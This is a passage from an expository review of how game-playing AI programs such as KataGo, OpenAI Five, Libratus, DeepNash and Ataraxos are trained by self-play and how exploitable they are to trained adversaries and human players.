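| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
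| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary from which the attacker started. This is why the last one is so high: the transformer had a short training run, and its attacker started from the original adversary. The additional training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 that the transformer itself needed. (A GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100.)

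### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer tried the first defense in December 2022. He wrote out positions with a cyclic attack under way and had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

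The developer kept adding positions as online players found new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues targeted the network that resulted from a year of these additions and found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo makes a pointless move that a person would not make, letting the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but Go's superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life.

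KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. The network may have learned to ignore superko in a shape that is usually harmless because the rule almost never changes the best move. The mistake is only a few moves deep, and search fixes it fairly well. The gift attack's success falls sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo with a single visit.

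The cyclic attack was harder to eliminate. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic adversary to its training. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits, and the new cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's May 2024 network had used. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine copied this attack successfully on his third attempt, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

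### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The developer's defense relied on people to notice each new attack and write it down. Tseng and colleagues automated this process in the second defense. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the attacker that had beaten it. In each round, they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker to beat it again.

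KataGo learned to defend against each new attacker within a round, winning more than 95% of their games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The attackers also tended to beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. Neither side was cycling through old strategies or forgetting how to beat past opponents, but after nine rounds the final attacker still won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

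Tseng and colleagues also trained fresh attackers that had played no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary, taken before it discovered rings, and still found a cyclic attack. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Another began each game by passing several times, for reasons that remain unclear, and won 91%. At 4,096 visits the two won only 4% and 5%, so the nine rounds gave some protection. They also reduced the program's ordinary strength slightly, by about 107 Elo at 4,096 visits.

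The procedure resembles a small two-sided league, with KataGo as the main agent and the attackers as exploiters, but it had less variety than a full league. Each attacker started from the one before it, and training gave no incentive to find a different strategy while the old one could still be made to work. All nine attackers used rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, but they differed enough that KataGo's defense against one often failed against the next.

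Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders. To save compute, the researchers stopped training several attackers early. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did especially badly against a KataGo with 16 or more visits, and a defender learns little from an opponent it can already beat. Nine rounds is also very few compared with the number of ways to arrange a ring and the stones around it.

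*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for weaknesses in a trained simulated-football agent without the computation needed to train an opponent. It makes small changes to a starting situation, such as where the ball is, and estimates how much worse the agent does there than a reference policy would. It saves the worst cases for each area of the field, which keeps the collection varied. A similar search in Go could find far more positions that a program plays badly than people can write by hand. It would not show whether an opponent could steer a real game into those positions, but that may not matter much for training a defender.

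Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a growing set of strategies, as policy-space response oracles do, or aiming directly for an equilibrium, as DeepNash does.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's 2022 network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighboring points. To recognize a ring of stones, such a network has to pass information around the ring from layer to layer. KataGo's developer suggested that the network might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer, the design behind large language models, can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might not have this problem.

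Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. At 65,536 visits it was about as strong as a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This retrained adversary also beat a convolutional network that the researchers had trained in the same way as the transformer, so the attack did not depend on a weakness peculiar to transformers.

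A test on an 11 × 11 board shows how specific the error is. The researchers set up a ring in a position that was winning for Black, and with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%.

Network design still makes some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a small convolutional network with one that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and had each network play the original adversary 720 times. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70% of games, and the mixed network lost in 24%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defense that Tseng and colleagues tested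 also looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new design is significantly stronger at almost the same speed. Tseng and colleagues had found transformers weaker than convolutional networks for the same amount of calculation, so their result about playing strength no longer holds in general. Their result about rings is separate, and greater strength offers little reassurance about it, because both of their networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they improved through self-play.

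### Does self-play cause the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing only one opponent, "identical in strength and reasoning process", may discourage exploration. When KataGo plays itself, one copy may build a ring that is in danger. Both copies misjudge the ring as safe for the same reasons, so the other copy doesn't attack it. Because the mistake goes unpunished, the game provides no training signal to correct it.

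Some evidence supports this. The programs that lost to cyclic attacks came from different teams but mostly shared this style of training. Self-play is also known to miss other parts of Go. KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from positions it would otherwise rarely reach, including some from a difficult corner sequence called the Flying Dagger. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained their transformer. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness.

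To save compute, Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19 × 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still usually lost to the cyclic attack. Its small size may explain some of those losses, but self-play evidently isn't necessary for the weakness. Large rings in danger are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training may fail because they provide too few examples. If so, a near-identical opponent does harm mainly by keeping the games within a narrow range.

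Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. Human players seldom see these rings, yet an amateur can count the liberties and capture the group inside. KataGo trained on many rings after its developer added them, and still failed on slightly different ones. This suggests that deep networks in general learn rules that work on nearly all their training examples but fail on unusual ones. Image classifiers, which aren't trained by self-play, have similar weaknesses. The Go experiments don't rule this explanation out, because every program in them uses a deep network.

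The evidence is therefore strongest that convolutional design is not the sole cause, and fairly strong that self-play is not a necessary one. It doesn't show how much a more varied set of opponents would help. Testing that would require training two programs with the same network and compute, one against itself and one against a varied population, and then attacking both with equal effort. Tseng and colleagues did not run this test, and their nine rounds added only one new kind of opponent.

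It is also possible that the defenders needed to train against more attacks. Training against any fixed attack took little compute and worked well, so a large enough collection might eventually cover the important cases. Wang and colleagues found that after KataGo's first defense, an attacker needed more compute to reach a given win rate, as one would expect if training were slowly removing KataGo's weaknesses. But failed attacks are hard to interpret. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a lot of search. Anyone who had stopped the training earlier would have concluded that KataGo was safe.

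## Dota 2: OpenAI Five and training against past versions

In training, AlphaGo Zero played only its latest accepted version. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, also trained against older versions of itself. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play it for four days to see whether people could exploit it.

### The game and the agent

Dota 2 has two teams of five players, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march between the bases along three paths, or lanes. Heroes collect gold and experience, mostly by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend them on items and stronger abilities. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.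 A game lasts about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes on a team. The program could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI banned a few items that let a player control several units at once. The network began with random parameters and did not search ahead. It trained for ten months, playing what OpenAI (2019) put at 45,000 years of Dota 2.

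Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five did not learn from human replays, but people still influenced its play. OpenAI's engineers wrote scripts that bought items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. They also used their knowledge of the game to design a detailed reward. Winning earned each hero 5 points, the same as collecting about 830 gold at the start of a game. Dying cost a point, and destroying towers earned points for the whole team. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play, to keep the much larger sums of gold late in the game from dominating training. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that two copies could not both profit by leaving each other alone.

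The shaped reward greatly sped up learning, and it probably affected style too. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently but needed far more training than usual. From watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

### Choosing opponents from the past

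OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against a past version from a growing pool in the other 20%. The past versions were included to prevent forgetting, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. For example, if recent versions have stopped attacking early, an agent can stop preparing for early attacks without losing any training games as a result, and then lose to a person who attacks early.

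Each past version $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the program draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

When the current agent beats version $i$, the score changes to

$$q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of versions in the pool and $\eta$ is a constant that OpenAI set to 0.01. When the past version wins, its score stays the same. After every ten iterations of training, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

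Suppose the pool holds 100 equally likely versions. Then $N p_i$ is 1, and losing a game lowers a version's score by 0.01, which cuts its weight $e^{q_i}$ by about 1%. That makes the version slightly less likely to be drawn, so its next defeat lowers its score by slightly more. Each defeat therefore removes about 1% of the original weight, and the weight halves after about 50 defeats.

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. If a version appears half as often, its score drops twice as much with each defeat, so in the long run the score depends on the share of games the agent wins against it, not on how many they play. If the agent beats one version in 60% of games and another in 90%, then after about 23,000 games against this pool the second will be half as likely as the first to be chosen as an opponent.

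This is a form of prioritised fictitious self-play, applied to a fifth of the games. It reacts slowly when the agent forgets how to beat an old version, because scores never rise. The old version regains its share of games only as the scores of other versions fall. Berner and colleagues found that the program chose almost all its opponents from recent versions while the agent was improving quickly, and from a much wider range as progress slowed.

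OpenAI did not train a comparable agent without games against past versions. OpenAI Five therefore shows that playing 80% of games against the current version and 20% against past versions can produce a very strong agent, but not how much the 20% contributed to its strength or style.

### From group fights to something more human

Berner and colleagues warn that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyze rigorously and that the reward probably influenced it. Their description relies on comments from people who played or watched the program, so it is much less precise than the move-matching figures for Go.

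At one stage of the project, all five heroes tended to gather in one lane and fight anyone who approached. This earned rewards quickly but gave up the gold available in the other two lanes. More generally, early versions tended to choose large group fights over building up resources. They could win in under 20 minutes if the first fights went well, but they had no way to recover if the other team avoided fighting and got ahead.

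The records of OpenAI's matches fit this description. In August 2018 OpenAI Five played eight games against strong human teams. It won three, in 17, 22 and 25 minutes, and lost five, in 36 to 52 minutes. In one of the losses, the audience had picked its heroes. After two of the losses, The Wire's *DotA Redux* observed that OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together unnecessarily and that the human players took advantage of this.

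Later versions played more like people. The Inquirer's 2018 article *‘Dota 2’ AI makes strides against world’s best players* noted that the program gave unusual priority to strengthening support heroes, whom professional teams usually leave poor. By the end of training, it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as people do, and had learned to avoid fights and gather gold when it was behind. In October 2018 it won two games that lasted 48 minutes each.

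Playing better opponents may have caused this change, but over the ten months OpenAI also lengthened the agent's time horizon from 60 seconds to 840. A longer horizon makes delayed rewards count for more. At 60 seconds, a reward ten minutes away counts for almost nothing, so an agent has little reason to collect gold for a later fight. At 840 seconds, the same reward counts about half as much as an immediate one. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, but they did not test whether it also fought less.

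### The differences that remained

The final agent still played differently from humans in some ways. OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth between areas of the map much more than human players, who usually assign each hero to one area and change this only occasionally. It often attacked with heroes that were low on health, when people become cautious, and seemed to judge well when the risk was worthwhile. It also readily used items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity.

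The game interface could explain part of this. OpenAI Five received all the information visible to its team as numbers, 7.5 times a second, while a person has to move the camera and click on things to see the same details. An agent that always has the exact health of every visible hero can safely take risks that would be reckless for a person. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019), an analysis for Dota players, attributed the program's win over the world champions mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as judging how long a hero would survive in a fight, and expressed doubt that people could learn much from those decisions.

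Reaction time is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI Five's average of 217 milliseconds was only slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of about 250. Unlike the program, though, people react more slowly when surprised. In a Reddit discussion during the public event, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, said that the program's lack of surprise mattered more than raw speed, and that people almost always won races to a prize that both sides expected.

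The scripts may also explain some strange behavior. OpenAI Five sometimes wasted wards, items that reveal part of the map, by placing four on the same spot. The developers could only guess why, but a script decided when to buy wards, and heroes often used unwanted items as soon as they were delivered to free space for better ones. Scripted purchasing may also have encouraged the program's general tendency to use things up, since for much of the game the script replaced any healing item a hero consumed.

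Other mistakes may have come from missing information. A player in the same discussion said that heroes walked into Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and left only after they were hurt. The player thought the program couldn't see where the spell was. A developer agreed that the team had left out some of what a human player can see.

The clearest effect of self-play that the developers described was to make OpenAI Five less aggressive. The program coordinated group fights extremely well, so its attacks with all five heroes were more dangerous than a human team's. But its training opponents were equally good at defending. A developer who posts as FakePsyho explained that the program therefore greatly undervalued such attacks against people. Training against itself had not taught it that human teams are easier to overrun.

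### Randomised training games

Training games that are too similar can leave a program unprepared for unfamiliar tactics. This happened to an earlier OpenAI program that played one-against-one Dota 2 in 2017 and had also learned entirely by self-play. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, the professional Pajkatt beat one version by luring it into a fight and then healing with items that included a magic wand. The program was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone who bought a wand so early.

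OpenAI Five's scripts would have caused the same problem, because they bought the same items for a given hero in every competitive game. OpenAI therefore added, removed and swapped items at random during training. It based the added items on statistics about what people usually buy for each hero, which were the only human game data in the system. OpenAI also drew both teams at random from the pool of heroes, and varied the heroes' starting gold, experience, speed and other attributes.

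OpenAI used some of its randomisation to help agents discover strategies. Roshan is a powerful monster, and the team that kills it gets a reward. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to avoid it, and later agents never tried to fight it even though they were strong enough to win. OpenAI randomised Roshan's health in each game so that agents would sometimes find it weak enough to kill.

To break up the five-hero group, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. Berner and colleagues later tested training without lane assignment and found that it had given little benefit. The agents might have stopped crowding into one lane even without it. However, the test measured how well the agents played, so it is weak evidence of how much lane assignment changed their style.

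All this variety came from changing the conditions of the game. OpenAI Five's opponents had unfamiliar items and heroes, but they were still current or past copies of the same agent and had learned the same ways of using them.

### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions, and won 2–0. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose unorthodox heroes for the first game to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. OG lost that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* notes that the program habitually paid to revive dead heroes immediately, even early in the game, when people usually save the gold.

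OpenAI Five also picked its own heroes. Its network could estimate each side's chance of winning from the first few moments of a game, so OpenAI calculated these estimates in advance for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams. The program then made the choice that gave it the highest estimated chance of winning, assuming the opponent replied as well as possible. OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

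These estimates came from self-play, so they measured how strong a hero was when OpenAI Five controlled it. They mostly matched human opinion but were low for Earthshaker, because the program had trouble with the geometry of a spell that creates a wall. OG picked Riki, which people play very differently than OpenAI Five does, so the program's estimate of that choice may not have been very informative.

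OG had to play a much reduced version of the game, with only 17 heroes. One commenter in a forum discussion started by the writer gwern argued that none of these heroes suited split pushing, in which fast heroes avoid the enemy group and destroy undefended buildings. Split pushing is the usual answer to a team that moves together. This is one player's opinion, but the limited choice of heroes did restrict both what OG could try and which strategies OpenAI Five could face in training.

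At the same event, OpenAI Five played alongside people, although in training its teammates had always been copies of itself. OpenAI described its ability to cooperate with people as rudimentary and reported that testers felt supported by their computer teammates. OpenAI did not compare how well the program played with people and how well it played with copies of itself.

### Four days against the public

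The public event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April. Shortly before it opened, Irpan (2019) predicted in *OpenAI Finals* that someone would find a "cheese" strategy (players' slang for an unsporting trick) that the program handled badly.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. OpenAI counted 7,215 wins, including 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, some right after the heroes were chosen. Without the abandoned games, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. It took 459 games for anyone to beat it, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The first team to do so was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

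Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories, and one of them won ten. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at most four of those won more than once. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row, but this would bring the total to at least 44.)

Neither Berner and colleagues nor GamesBeat explains how one team managed ten wins. The best account of how people won in general comes from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who spoke partway through the event and is quoted in Sputnik International's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019). He said that successful teams used every weakness they could find, including some in the scripted parts of the program, built up resources gradually, and made sure to "never engage Five in a fair fight". Teams had beaten OpenAI Five in much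 the same way in 2018, although it had since become much better at long games.

OpenAI had frozen the program a few days before the event, so it could not adapt. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes teams repeating whatever had worked, and players pooled their discoveries about the program's weaknesses. Letting the program learn from these games would hardly have helped. While the event was still running, an OpenAI developer noted that all the games so far amounted to less play than about one minute of training, so they would have been a tiny fraction of the training data next to millions of self-play games.

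Even so, nobody found an easy trick for beating OpenAI Five. Brockman said afterwards that it had none of the easily exploited flaws common in hand-written game bots. GamesBeat's figures support him. The 115 players who beat it had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held Dota 2's highest rank. Teams that won at least once won only about 24% of their games. By contrast, an expert who had studied the cyclic attack beat a top KataGo bot in over 90% of games. OpenAI's 2017 program had been easier to trick. At a public event where people played it more than 1,000 times, some confused it by luring creeps into chasing them until dozens had gathered, a situation that never arose in its self-play.

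The Arena is weaker evidence that OpenAI Five had no such flaw. Players used KataGo for about three years before researchers trained an adversary that exposed its trouble with rings. The Arena lasted four days, and OpenAI then retired OpenAI Five from competition. Berner and colleagues don't report training an adversary against it.

OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its system. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against it. By the same calculation as for KataGo, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96, about as high as KataGo's. But Rerun had not trained against OpenAI Five and became the better player through ordinary self-play, while KataGo's adversary loses to novices. Both kinds of defeat raise exploitability equally, so a high figure doesn't by itself show that an agent makes mistakes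 a person would avoid.

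## Poker, Stratego and Generals.io: aiming for play that cannot be exploited

KataGo and OpenAI Five trained to beat copies of themselves, and that training did not directly aim to make them hard to exploit. Poker researchers have had to consider exploitability from the start because players hide their cards. A Go player loses nothing by predictably choosing the best move, whereas predictable betting in poker can reveal a player's hand. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon stop calling. A good player therefore also bets with some weak hands, in proportions that opponents can't take advantage of.

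Hidden information also makes simple self-play risky. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that best responses in such games tend to cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that an agent trained this way can end up as exploitable as possible.

### Averaging the past with a neural network

Brown's fictitious play relies on exact best responses and a complete record of past play. In 2015 Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver adapted it to games with many moves by using machine learning to approximate both.

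Heinrich and Silver followed this in 2016 with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which gives each player two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the opponents. The other learns to imitate the average of the player's own past best responses, and this average network provides the final strategy. During training, players mostly follow their average networks but sometimes follow their best-response networks, which generates new behavior to imitate.

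The average has to account for how likely each version is to reach a situation. Suppose one past version always raises in the first round and then bluffs, while another never raises and never bluffs. A player who picks one of them at random for each whole hand will always bluff after raising, since only the first version raises. Averaging the two separately at each decision would make the player bluff only half the time after raising. The imitating network avoids this error because it learns from hands that the best responses played.

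Heinrich and Silver found that NFSP approached an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, while the ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried did not. Rudolph and colleagues consider games of this size a poor guide to larger ones. In Leduc hold'em, a network keeps seeing the same few situations and needs to get the probabilities almost exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play reasonably in situations it has never seen.

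### Solving the game among known strategies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the average with a calculation. The method repeats a loop:

1. Play the existing policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks one policy before the match, and find its equilibrium, which is usually a mixture of policies.
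3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the table and start again.

No policy in the table can beat the mixture, so step 3 searches for one outside it that can. With exact best responses, exploitability eventually falls to zero. But the search takes a lot of computation, because each pass through the loop is a complete reinforcement learning problem and some games need a very large number of passes.

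### Libratus and the overbet

The best-known poker programs of the 2010s used another method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Regret is how much better a player would have done by choosing differently. Someone who plays rock and loses to paper scores −1, but would have scored 0 with paper and 1 with scissors, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, here one third for paper and two thirds for scissors. CFR applies this rule separately at every decision in the game, weighting each regret by how likely the opponent's play and the cards were to lead there. If both players do this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

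Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built with CFR, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It did not use neural networks, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as a neural-network program. In an interview they reproduce, Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Opponents holding the second-best possible hand might still spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

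A simplified case shows why such a bet can be sound. Suppose the pot is $P$, and a player who has either the best possible hand or nothing bets $B$. The opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling wins $P + B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ otherwise, so it breaks even when the share of bets that are bluffs is

$$x = \frac{B}{P + 2B}.$$

With a $100 pot, up to one third of a player's $100 bets can be bluffs without the opponent gaining by calling. For $10,000 bets, the share rises to 49.8%, so the player can win the pot with more weak hands. But someone who gets the proportions wrong risks $10,000 to win $100, which is probably why professionals associated such large bets with bad players.

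There is good evidence that Libratus was hard to exploit, although nobody measured its exploitability in the full game. At the end of each day, the organizers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, whereas players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals could therefore study its bluffs in detail, and they still lost. Brown says that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker. Overbets looked odd for the same reason as many of AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves, which is that people had neglected a good idea.

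### DeepNash: a penalty that moves

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both pieces and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. Ranks go up to 10, but the spy, the weakest movable piece, can capture the 10 by attacking it. Each player has more than $10^{33}$ possible starting arrangements, while a Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands. Basic CFR cannot be used for Stratego because it stores numbers for every situation in the game.

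*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego by self-play, without human games or search. Its method, regularised Nash dynamics, stops strategies from cycling by penalising them for moving away from a reference policy.

First, it changes the rewards. If a player chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the reference policy chooses it with probability $\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)$, the player pays

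$$\eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)}$$

and the opponent receives the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Second, both players learn in this altered game, making actions more likely when they do better than average. The penalty guarantees that they settle at a single point instead of circling. That point is an equilibrium of the altered game but not of the original one. Third, the method makes this point the new reference policy and starts again.

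Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, while the other wins if they differ. The reference policy for both players starts at 99.9% heads, with $\eta = 0.2$. Learning settles with the first player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. Applying the same equations with these policies as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%. After four rounds, both players are within one percentage point of the 50% equilibrium.

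In this small game the steps provably lead to an equilibrium. DeepNash replaces the exact calculations with a large network and estimates from sampled games. Perolat and colleagues say that estimating a best response during training would be intractable in Stratego, so their claim that DeepNash reached an approximate equilibrium rests on how well it played.

### How DeepNash played

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third there. Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from these games. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent brought up its spy to capture the supposed 10, and the scout took the spy. In another, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that suggested a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its 9,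 probably because this would have revealed the 9.

DeepNash's Stratego play is not especially strange. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* calls several of its tactical decisions humanlike. DeepNash occasionally left its flag without bombs around it, but experts such as the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who worked on the project, think players should sometimes do this to stay unpredictable.

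DeepNash made odd mistakes because its network gave every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. An agent with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves, so an opponent can shuffle pieces and wait for a mistake. DeepMind therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities. It also added a check that looked two steps ahead for obvious errors, and a rule for remembering which attacks each side had passed up.

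Neither the check nor the memory rule significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy without them, and both seemed useful only against people. This is direct evidence that self-play can leave mistakes unexploited, as it may have done with KataGo's rings. DeepMind also had to stop DeepNash from repeatedly threatening the same piece by moving back and forth, which annoyed people and turned some winning games into draws. DeepNash had no human training data, but human testers influenced how the final version played.

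The Gravon results are weak evidence that DeepNash was hard to exploit. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left the site by 2022. The remaining players didn't know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to search for a weakness. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

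### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues later built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. In 2025 it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received extra money for each win or draw. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

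Ataraxos trained against its current self, with no league or pool of past versions. It used a policy gradient method, which adjusts a network directly towards actions that led to better results. The method builds on an earlier algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, whose next policy is the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

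Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy. The first penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and the second prevents large changes. For Ataraxos's moves, the reference is close to random play. DeepNash repeatedly changed its reference policy, whereas Ataraxos kept the reference fixed and gradually reduced the first penalty. When Sokota and colleagues reduced this penalty too fast, the agent improved quickly at first but became predictable and often easy to exploit.

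Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3–4.5 million for DeepNash. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates possible continuations against a copy of itself, and adjusts its choice. Searching raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. But when the researchers removed the penalty for straying from the original network's choice, the rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search. The search had found moves that exploited quirks of the simulated copy and failed against other opponents.

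People who played Ataraxos found its style unusual. It put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and placed its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It avoided some common bluffs and used others that people think are too risky. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players found rude. Players also described it as "preternaturally lucky" because its gambles kept working. Its starting arrangements were less predictable than people's, but the training objective rewarded randomness in them, so the opponents it trained against may not be the main reason for that unpredictability.

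These are only players' impressions, and the evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit comes from games against people, not a trained adversary. That evidence is still much better than the evidence for DeepNash. In Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per side, Niemeijer played 50 games against a version without search and lost 21–26, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more against a version with search that used the same starting arrangements, and lost 14–31, with 5 draws. His experience from the first 50 games didn't make up for the strength that search added. His 14 wins don't imply a flaw, since even an equilibrium strategy loses many games when luck and hidden information matter this much.

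### Does simple self-play have lower exploitability?

Ataraxos's success raises the question of whether more elaborate methods were ever necessary. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested this in five games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response to an agent. One was a bluffing game with dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of distinct situations in which a player must make a decision, far more than Leduc hold'em.

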